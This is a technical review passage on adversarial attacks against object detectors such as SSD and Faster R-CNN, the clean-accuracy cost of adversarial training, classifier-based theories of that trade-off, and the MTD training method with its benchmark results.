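# The clean-accuracy cost of adversarially robust object detectors, and designs that separate clean and adversarial gradients

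## How detectors are attacked and how the clean cost is measured

An object detector finds and labels the objects in an image. Given a photograph of a street, it produces a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Autonomous driving, video surveillance and medical imaging all use detectors built on deep neural networks. Like image classifiers, the simpler models that give one label to a whole image, these detectors are vulnerable to small, carefully computed changes in pixel values. An attacker can use such changes to make an accurate detector miss most of the objects in a scene or report objects that do not exist.

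A clean image is one that no attacker has altered. An attacker makes an adversarial image by changing a clean one, within a fixed limit, to make the model err. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the detector throughout its training and train it on the resulting images. Detectors trained this way keep part of their accuracy under attack but lose accuracy on clean images, commonly about 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This loss is called the clean cost. Most attempts to reduce it change the training procedure, and some also change the network. For example, RobustDet, a detector that Dong, Wei and Lin published in 2022, applies different filter weights to clean and adversarial images so that training on one kind interferes less with training on the other.

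### What a detector outputs

For each object, a detector outputs four numbers that give the position, width and height of a box, and a list of class probabilities that includes one for "background". The network has two main parts. The backbone turns pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and shapes at each location. The head turns the feature maps into boxes and class scores. Developers usually take the backbone from a classifier trained on a large image collection such as ImageNet, attach a head, and train the whole network on detection images.

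A one-stage detector does all of this in a single pass. *SSD* (2015), by Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, describes a network that places a fixed set of default boxes on six feature maps of decreasing size, with four or six boxes of different shapes at each location. For every default box, the network predicts a score per class and four offsets that move and resize the box to fit the object. The version for 300 × 300 pixel images produces 8,732 boxes per image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018).

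*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. A small region proposal network slides over the backbone's feature map and scores nine reference boxes at each position for whether they contain an object of any class. A second module takes the best proposals (300 per image in the paper's experiments), classifies each one and adjusts its box. Both modules use the same backbone features. Liu and colleagues measured SSD at 59 images per second, against 7 for Faster R-CNN, with about the same accuracy.

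Either way, many of the raw boxes land on the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the others that overlap it heavily, and repeating with the next-highest box that remains. A change in the class scores alone can therefore alter which box is kept.

Training needs a single number to push down, and the detection loss supplies it as a class loss plus a box loss. For an image with $K$ labelled objects, where object $i$ has class $y_i$ and box $b_i$ and the detector predicts $\hat y_i$ and $\hat b_i$,

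$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{cls}}(\hat y_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{loc}}(\hat b_i, b_i).$$

The class term is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the probability on the correct class falls. The box term measures how far the predicted coordinates are from the true ones. Actual detectors add further rules. In SSD, for example, default boxes that match no object contribute to the class loss as background examples but not to the box loss.

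### How researchers score detection

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the true one, so a benchmark needs a rule for when a prediction counts as correct. The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is exactly 0.5. For an IoU of 0.95, the shift must be less than 3 per cent of the width.

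Once the threshold is fixed, the evaluator ranks the detections of each class by confidence. Moving down the ranking, it tracks precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all true objects found so far). Average precision (AP) summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and the benchmark averages AP over classes. AP50 is this class average at an IoU threshold of 0.5; early papers call it mAP. The stricter COCO AP also averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it penalises boxes that only roughly fit the object.

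Studies in this area often use PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, and the usual protocol trains on 16,551 images and tests on 4,952. MS-COCO is harder and has 80 classes, with 118,287 training and 5,000 test images in its 2017 version. Papers normally report AP50 on VOC, while on COCO they may report either AP50 or AP averaged over IoU thresholds.

### The budget and the attacks

An attack needs a limit, because an attacker free to repaint the picture could defeat any detector. The usual limit is a budget, written $\epsilon$: no pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$ on the scale of 0 to 255, though every pixel may move. A budget of 8 is therefore about 3 per cent of the range. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found the changes at that budget noticeable but not severe. Far less was enough to break an ordinary SSD, whose AP50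 on VOC fell from about 72 to about 4 at a budget of 2. (Patch attacks, which paint a visible sticker over part of the scene, follow other rules.)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes do so much. Consider a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. Move each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The change per pixel stays fixed while the effect grows with the number of pixels, and a 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 input values. Their argument is that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. It leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

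$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct labels and $\theta$ the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM takes a single step, changing every pixel by the full budget in that direction.

One step is quick but crude, since the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide eight grey levels away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the simple refinement of taking several smaller steps and clipping the result to the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this iterated attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), and under that name it became the standard test:

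$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the distance each pixel moves in one step. The projection $\Pi$ keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its clean value. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step.

The step size in PGD matters a good deal for detectors. If the budget is 8 and PGD starts from the clean image, a step size of 8 limits each pixel to offsets of −8, 0 or +8 from its clean value, however many steps the attacker takes. A step size of 2 allows nine different offsets, so the search is finer.

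Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. Their evidence came from classifiers on small images (the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets), so the conjecture is only a working assumption for detectors. It also assumes that PGD is run well enough to reach those high losses.

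With a classifier there is one loss to raise. A detector has two, which gives the attacker a choice:

- The classification attack runs PGD on the class loss alone. Papers write it A_cls.
- The localization attack runs PGD on the box loss alone (A_loc or A_reg).
- The class-wise attack (A_cwa) raises both losses but weights each object according to how many objects of its class the image contains. In a picture of ten people and one dog, an attack on the ordinary sum would spend most of its effort on the people.

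Zhang and Wang found that attacking one of a detector's losses damages both its classifications and its boxes. On a standard SSD, before non-maximum suppression, images built to raise the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and images built to raise the box loss also lowered classification accuracy. They attribute this to the shared backbone, since a disturbance there reaches everything computed from its features. After suppression, they observed wrong labels on well-placed boxes, missing objects, and boxes that contained no object.

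All of these are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. If the detector contains a defensive component, a white-box adaptive attack differentiates through that component too. This assumes more access than a real attacker may have, but it is a sound test because a defence that works only while the attacker is unaware of it may fail once the attacker learns how it works.

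### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. With the detection loss in place of their classification loss, it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,b)} \Big( \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y, b\big) \Big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the detector, $\delta$ the change to the image, $y$ and $b$ the true classes and boxes, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training data. The limit on $\delta$ applies to each pixel value separately.

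The inner loop maximizes the loss. For each batch of training images, the trainer holds the weights fixed and runs an attack to find changes to the images that make the loss high. The outer loop then minimizes the loss on those altered images by updating the weights, with the images held fixed and the original labels and boxes as the correct answers. The trainer runs new attacks on the next batch using the updated weights, because a model trained on adversarial images made in advance would learn to handle those images but still be fooled by new ones.

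Random noise cannot replace the inner loop. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM images. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9 per cent. After training on images in which each pixel was randomly made lighter or darker by the same amount, the error was still 86.2 per cent, because random changes mostly cancel out.

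Each inner step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, so many researchers use fewer steps during training. Zhang and Wang, for example, trained with a one-step attack from a random starting point and kept the longer PGD attacks for testing. Training methods also differ in whether they include clean images. The formula above uses only adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues instead minimised an equal mixture of the clean and adversarial losses, so gradients from both kinds of image act on the same weights. In what follows, plain adversarial training means adversarially training a detector on its ordinary summed loss, without special treatment of the class and box terms.

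### The clean cost

The clean cost is a detector's AP on clean images after normal training minus its AP on clean images after robust training. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) trained and attacked several detectors under one protocol, using VOC images, a budget of 8, and 20 PGD steps with a step size of 2. Their AP50 figures are below.

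| Detector and training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| SSD, standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| SSD, plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |

For Faster R-CNN, the clean cost is 80.4 − 58.5 = 21.9 points, more than a quarter of the detector's original accuracy, while AP50 under the classification attack rises from 0.1 to 19.0. This is a poor trade-off for users who are seldom attacked. AP does not strictly average across mixed sets of images, but if it did, the robust detector would score higher overall only when more than half of the images were attacked. The trade-off looks better under the localization attack, where the gain is 40.1 points, so a paper that reports only its most favourable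 attack can make the same clean cost seem worthwhile.

Clean costs are comparable only within one setup. Zhang and Wang also trained SSD adversarially on VOC at 300 × 300 pixels with a budget of 8, and their clean AP50 fell from 72.1 to 38.7, a drop of 33.4 points. Li and colleagues found a drop of 21.4 points under nominally the same conditions. Part of the gap may arise because Zhang and Wang trained every model from scratch, while Li and colleagues began adversarial training from a detector that already worked on clean VOC images. Resolution also varies, even within the table above, where Faster R-CNN used images of 1000 × 600 pixels and SSD used much smaller ones.

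A larger attack budget can also come with a smaller loss of clean accuracy when the baselines differ. On COCO, Li and colleagues used a budget of 4, and plain adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 by 21.0 points. Zhang and Wang used a budget of 8, and their own training method lowered SSD's by only 12.0. Their loss was smaller largely because their standard SSD started at just 39.8 points, compared with 62.2 for the Faster R-CNN. The same $\epsilon$ does not always mean the same limit either. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found one published attack that applies $\epsilon$ to each step rather than to the total change, and another that changed images by 7 when $\epsilon$ was 5.

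The choice of metric can change how large the loss in clean accuracy looks. For the same COCO Faster R-CNN, the robust detector scores 21.0 points lower in AP50 and 16.1 points lower in COCO AP, so the loss looks smaller under COCO AP, the stricter metric. As a share of the standard detector's score, however, the loss is larger under COCO AP, at 40 per cent compared with 34 per cent for AP50.

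## Why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy: explanations from classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Adversarial training also lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. Researchers first worked out the main explanations in classifiers because they are simpler to analyse. The size of the drop depends on the budget and on the images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 92.2 per cent with normal training. With adversarial training it was 89.6 per cent at a budget of 2, 86.5 at 4 and 79.6 at 8. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial training at a budget of about 77 lowered clean accuracy by only two points.

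Tsipras and colleagues tested whether clean accuracy dropped only because those networks saw no clean images during training. They made half of each training batch clean. At a budget of 8, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 84.7 per cent, still 7.5 points below normal training. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under attack, fell from 41.9 to 37.6 per cent.

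The explanations that follow differ mainly on what causes the loss of clean accuracy. The cause may be the images themselves, in which case no training method can remove the loss, or it may be limited data and imperfect training.

### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which the trade-off is certain. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak features. The strong feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.3$, each of the 100 weak features has the same sign as the label only 62 per cent of the time.

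Together the weak features are far more reliable. Their average has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so it falls on the wrong side of zero only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87 per cent of the time. (The paper states the general result, that accuracy exceeds 99 per cent once $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.3 here.)

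Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.6, twice the mean of a weak feature. Shifting each weak feature against the label moves their average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, and accuracy drops to 0.13 per cent. The same shift only reduces a strong feature value of 1 to 0.4, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training drops the weak features that normal training favours, which lowers clean accuracy by 4.87 points.

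A cleverer classifier that combines both kinds of feature cannot escape. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against this attacker, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. The reason is that the attacked weak features have exactly the distribution of clean weak features from the other class. When the strong feature and the weak ones disagree, the input may be an attacked one, or a clean one whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The bound therefore also covers a classifier that first guesses whether an input is adversarial and then switches features, and more training data does not loosen it.

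In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that standard image datasets contain many features that predict the label well but become unreliable after small changes to the image. They tested this by altering the training data. One altered dataset kept only the features that survive an attack, and a network trained normally on it was partly robust. For another, they altered each image slightly towards a different class and labelled it as that class, so that only fragile features could link image and label. Most of those labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on them still classified ordinary clean images well.

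It is less clear what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of features that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily alter. On that view, a robust network loses real detail as well as quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are in general. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial images exploit no such feature, only a flaw in one particular set of weights. These images give no reason to expect adversarial training to lower clean accuracy, since a network can lose such a flaw without losing anything useful.

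If fragile features cause the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should grow with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget makes more features unreliable. It should also persist however many images the developer collects. Tsipras and colleagues saw the first effect in a linear classifier that distinguished fives from sevens. Normal training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. They also trained a classifier normally on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and it became robust without adversarial training.

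### Clean error plus boundary error

A second account starts from bookkeeping. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, its error rate under attack, into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the error rate on clean images. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly when clean but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary within the perturbation budget.

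This equation holds for every classifier, so it does not by itself show that lowering one part raises the other. The paper illustrates that trade-off with an artificial example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100 per cent because every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50 per cent, and its robust error is the same because an attacker cannot change its answer.

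The practical result was a training method called TRADES, which lets the developer choose a balance between the two errors. Its loss is

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \max_{|x'-x| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term of TRADES is the ordinary class loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean image $x$ and the adversarial image $x'$, and the inner attack searches for the $x'$ that makes this difference largest. Plain adversarial training instead compares the prediction for $x'$ with the true label. The second term does not use the true label, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

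The trade-off weight is $1/\lambda$, which many later papers write as $\beta$. A small weight brings training close to normal training. A very large one favours predictions that hardly change with the input, and in the striped example it leads to the classifier that always answers "positive". Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a small network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8, with these results in per cent:

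| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

At higher weights, the network loses more clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0.

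TRADES mostly describes and manages the trade-off rather than explaining it, but one comparison shows that part of the clean accuracy lost under the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was avoidable. On a larger network, their method reached 87.3 per cent clean and 47.0 per cent robust accuracy, while TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 88.6 and 49.1 per cent. A normally trained network of the same design reached 95.3 per cent clean accuracy, however, so TRADES left most of the gap open.

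### Too little data

Robustness may also need more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points that form round clouds with opposite centres in $d$ dimensions. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1 per cent clean error. The number of examples needed to reduce robust error to 1 per cent grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. They proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

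For a fixed budget, then, the extra data needed grows as the square root of the number of input values. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, and about 520 for a 300 × 300 colour image. These figures only illustrate the trend, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

A large network that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on almost all its training images but reached only 47 per cent robust accuracy on test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87 per cent. The shortage of data explains the low robust accuracy well, but it does not directly explain why clean accuracy falls, since the number of clean images is unchanged.

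Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that extra training points can raise clean error even when every label is correct and a perfect model exists. Their example is a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). That point fixes the third weight but leaves the other two open. The learning rule selects the solution with the smallest weights, so it sets both to 0, which is correct for the second weight but off by 1 for the first.

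Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now off by 0.5. If the inputs are uncorrelated and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the average squared sizes of the first two, the clean error goes from

$$v_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac14\,(v_1 + v_2).$$

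The extra point therefore increases the error whenever $v_2$ is more than three times $v_1$. With $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. A neural network is in a similar position because it has more weights than its data can determine. Adversarial images constrain the network's predictions near the training images, but this may make its predictions elsewhere less accurate.

With enough data to determine every weight, the loss of clean accuracy disappears. This account predicts that the loss shrinks as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend. With very few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only as they added more. Neither set of experiments can show what happens with unlimited data, which is the main point on which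 the two accounts disagree.

An experiment with unlabelled images provides stronger support. In robust self-training, a normally trained model labels a large pool of extra images, and a second model trains on them adversarially. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that this mostly removed the loss of clean accuracy in a curve-fitting problem. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone, regardless of the number of labelled images. Since the extra labels came from a model, not people, at least part of the loss must come from having too few images.

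### Classes that lie further apart than the budget

Raghunathan and colleagues also argued that the trade-off is not inherent, because people do not notice the changes that these attacks make, so human vision is already a robust and accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the brittle patterns that machines use.

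Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes lie in the data. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. If two images of different classes are more than twice the budget apart, an attacker cannot turn them into the same picture. The table gives their smallest distances on a scale of 0 to 255.

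| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Every distance exceeds twice the perturbation budget after excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a distance of 24 against the required 16.

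Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separated in this way, a perfect robust classifier exists. It computes the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. If two classes are at least 54 apart and the attacker moves an image by 8, the image is still within 8 of its own class and at least 46 from the other. Computing these distances exactly requires every image that could belong to each class, but a developer has only a sample, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the classifier.

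Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8 per cent of clean training images correctly but only 83.5 per cent of clean test images, compared with 100 and 93.8 per cent for a normally trained network. Almost all of the loss in clean accuracy therefore occurred on images the network had not seen. They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the clean gain was under one point, and the network remained more than seven points behind normal training.

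Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic. Their separation theorem is compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two cover different kinds of data. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so the two classes overlap and the separation theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to the striped example behind TRADES, where the classes touch. The dispute is over whether photographs resemble these examples or data with separated classes.

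The measured distances do not settle that dispute, because a sample from the artificial problem would also look well separated. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the worked example, two inputs from opposite classes lie within twice the budget only if they differ by less than 1.2 in all 100 weak features. The chance of that is about 1 in $10^{25}$ for any given pair, yet no classifier can exceed 95 per cent robust accuracy on the distribution the sample came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern finite datasets and do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. Their stronger claim, that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, depends on the further assumption that the datasets represent that distribution well.

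Even where a robust classifier exists, there may not be enough data to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple algorithm learns a perfectly accurate one. The paper uses these problems to caution that a robust classifier may still not be learnable. This puts Yang and colleagues' argument closer to the data-shortage account than their emphasis on training methods suggests.

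### Evidence from 2026

Recent experiments mostly support the view that ordinary adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more than it has to. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images left robustness almost unchanged and, with a suitable setting, raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the remaining images badly reduced robustness. Training with full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary thus seems to lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness.

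Clean accuracy also depends on how the training attack takes its steps. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studied single-step adversarial training, which takes relatively little compute, and varied the step size during training, whereas earlier methods had mostly kept it fixed. The resulting networks matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier single-step methods and had higher clean accuracy.

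Neither result rules out fragile features as the cause of the remaining accuracy loss. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still cite Tsipras and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues for the main explanations of the trade-off. In a large pre-trained classifier, they found that 5 per cent of the weights received 67.7 per cent of the total adversarial gradient. Setting those weights to zero after training cut robust accuracy from 43.6 to 3.7 per cent, while zeroing a random 5 per cent cut it only to 39.5. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0 to 29.8 per cent, although the paper presents these weights as specific to robustness. Accuracy on clean images evidently depends on many of the same weights, so training on clean and adversarial images could well move those weights in different directions.

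The claim that the entire loss of clean accuracy is a fixed property of the data now looks the weakest of the competing claims, since extra images and better training have each recovered some of that accuracy. The opposite claim, that none of the loss is inherent, is still unproven, and no method described here matched the clean accuracy of normal training on CIFAR-10.

### What changes for a detector

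These studies all used classifiers, so applying their explanations to detectors is an inference. A detector makes many more decisions per image than a classifier. SSD, for example, classifies thousands of default boxes, and each has its own boundary that an attacker may try to cross. The budget applies to each pixel separately, so changing the pixels around one object does not reduce the budget for changing those around another.

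Most of those boxes contain only background. A detector that labels every box as background is therefore right about nearly all of them, and no small change to the image will alter its predictions, just as with the classifier that always predicts "positive". Training that rewards stable predictions may push a detector some way towards this solution. It would then miss objects in clean images, especially those it had previously detected with low confidence.

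The classifier theories apply less well to the box loss. Classes can be separated by a measurable distance, but box positions are continuous, so moving an object by even one pixel moves its correct box. An argument based on separated classes would have to be restated in terms of how far a box can drift before it counts as wrong. The class and box losses also share a backbone, and their gradients can conflict, which may lower clean accuracy for a reason that doesn't apply to classifiers.

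Training data is also scarcer. PASCAL VOC has only a third as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each 300 × 300 pixel image has 88 times as many input values. The image count somewhat understates VOC's data, because many of its images contain several labelled objects. If scarce data causes much of the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should be larger on VOC than on the much larger COCO dataset at the same budget. Li and colleagues' figures don't allow this comparison, because they used a smaller budget on COCO than on VOC.

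## The first adversarially trained detectors, 2019 to 2021

By 2019 researchers had published at least eight attacks on object detectors, but it was unclear whether any training method could make a detector resist them. In Zhang and Wang's classification, five of the eight raise only the class loss and three also raise the box loss. Developers already train detectors on both losses, so adversarial training on those losses was a natural defence to try. Zhang and Wang's method, MTD (for "multi-task domain"), differs from plain adversarial training only in how it makes the training images.

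### Why MTD does not attack the summed loss

An attack on either the classification loss or the localization loss damages both the labels and the boxes, but raising each loss requires partly different changes to the image. Zhang and Wang plotted the gradients of the two losses with respect to each pixel value against each other and found that they differed in size and often in direction.

They also attacked one clean image from many random starting points, using the class loss for some runs and the box loss for others. They mapped the resulting images in two dimensions so that similar images lay close together. The class-loss and box-loss images overlapped, but each group also had a region of its own.

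A small example shows how the gradients can conflict. Suppose brightening one pixel by one grey level raises the class loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2, while brightening a second pixel raises the class loss by 1 and lowers the box loss by 2. The summed gradients are +1 and −1, so an attack on the summed loss brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. If each pixel can change by up to 8 grey levels, the class loss rises by 16 and the box loss does not change. An attack on the class loss alone would have brightened both pixels and raised that loss by 32.

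MTD avoids this interference by attacking the losses separately. For each training image, the trainer does the following:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the clean image. Both attacks start from this point.
2. Compute the gradient of the class loss, move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises this loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Return to the same starting point and do the same with the box loss.
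4. Run the detector on both images and keep the one with the higher total loss.
5. Update the weights to lower the total loss on that image, using the original labels and boxes.

The trainer chooses separately for each image, so one batch can contain images from both attacks. It contains no clean images. In the notation of the min-max problem, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\bar x \,\in\, S_{\text{cls}} \cup S_{\text{loc}}} L_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(\bar x), y, b\big),$$

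where $S_{\text{cls}}$ holds the images within the budget that maximise the class loss, and $S_{\text{loc}}$ holds those that maximise the box loss. Steps 2 and 3 only approximate these maxima, since each takes a single step.

In principle, this restriction weakens the training attack, because the highest total loss within the two sets cannot exceed the highest within the whole budget. In the two-pixel example, the attack on the sum raises the total loss by 16, while the class-only and box-only attacks each leave it unchanged. However, the example assumes that the losses are exactly linear. Real losses curve over a step of eight grey levels, so a step on the summed loss may raise it by less than a linear estimate from the gradient. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which attack makes better training images, and MTD has to be judged by its results.

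### The clean cost of MTD

Zhang and Wang compared five versions of SSD on VOC, all with VGG-16, an older image classifier, as the backbone. They tested each version with attacks on the two losses and with two published attacks not used in training, DAG and RAP. DAG assigns wrong labels to the objects and changes the image until the detector predicts those labels. RAP, designed for two-stage detectors, combines a class term with a box term. The table gives AP50 at a budget of 8.

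| Loss attacked in training | Clean images | Clean cost | Classification attack | Localization attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 72.1 | – | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box loss only | 51.9 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Summed loss | 38.7 | 33.4 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

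Training on the summed loss gave the lowest clean AP50. MTD scored 9.3 points higher than summed-loss training on clean images and 10.8 points higher under the classification attack. MTD also scored 7.3 points higher than class-only training under the classification attack, but their other scores differed by 1.5 points or less.

Box-only training reduced clean accuracy the least, but the detector was much weaker against DAG. Oddly, the detector trained only on the box loss resisted attacks on the classification loss better than the one trained only on the classification loss, and the reverse held for attacks on the box loss. Zhang and Wang concluded that a developer cannot know in advance which single loss to use, and gave this as a practical reason to use both.

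Some of the other attacks had little effect. RAP lowered MTD's AP50 by only about 3 points from its clean score. Zhang and Wang also tried transferred attacks, which use images computed against a different detector or backbone. MTD scored between 49.1 and 49.5 on these images, slightly above its 48.0 on clean ones, so these attacks provide little evidence of how much adversarial training had improved its robustness.

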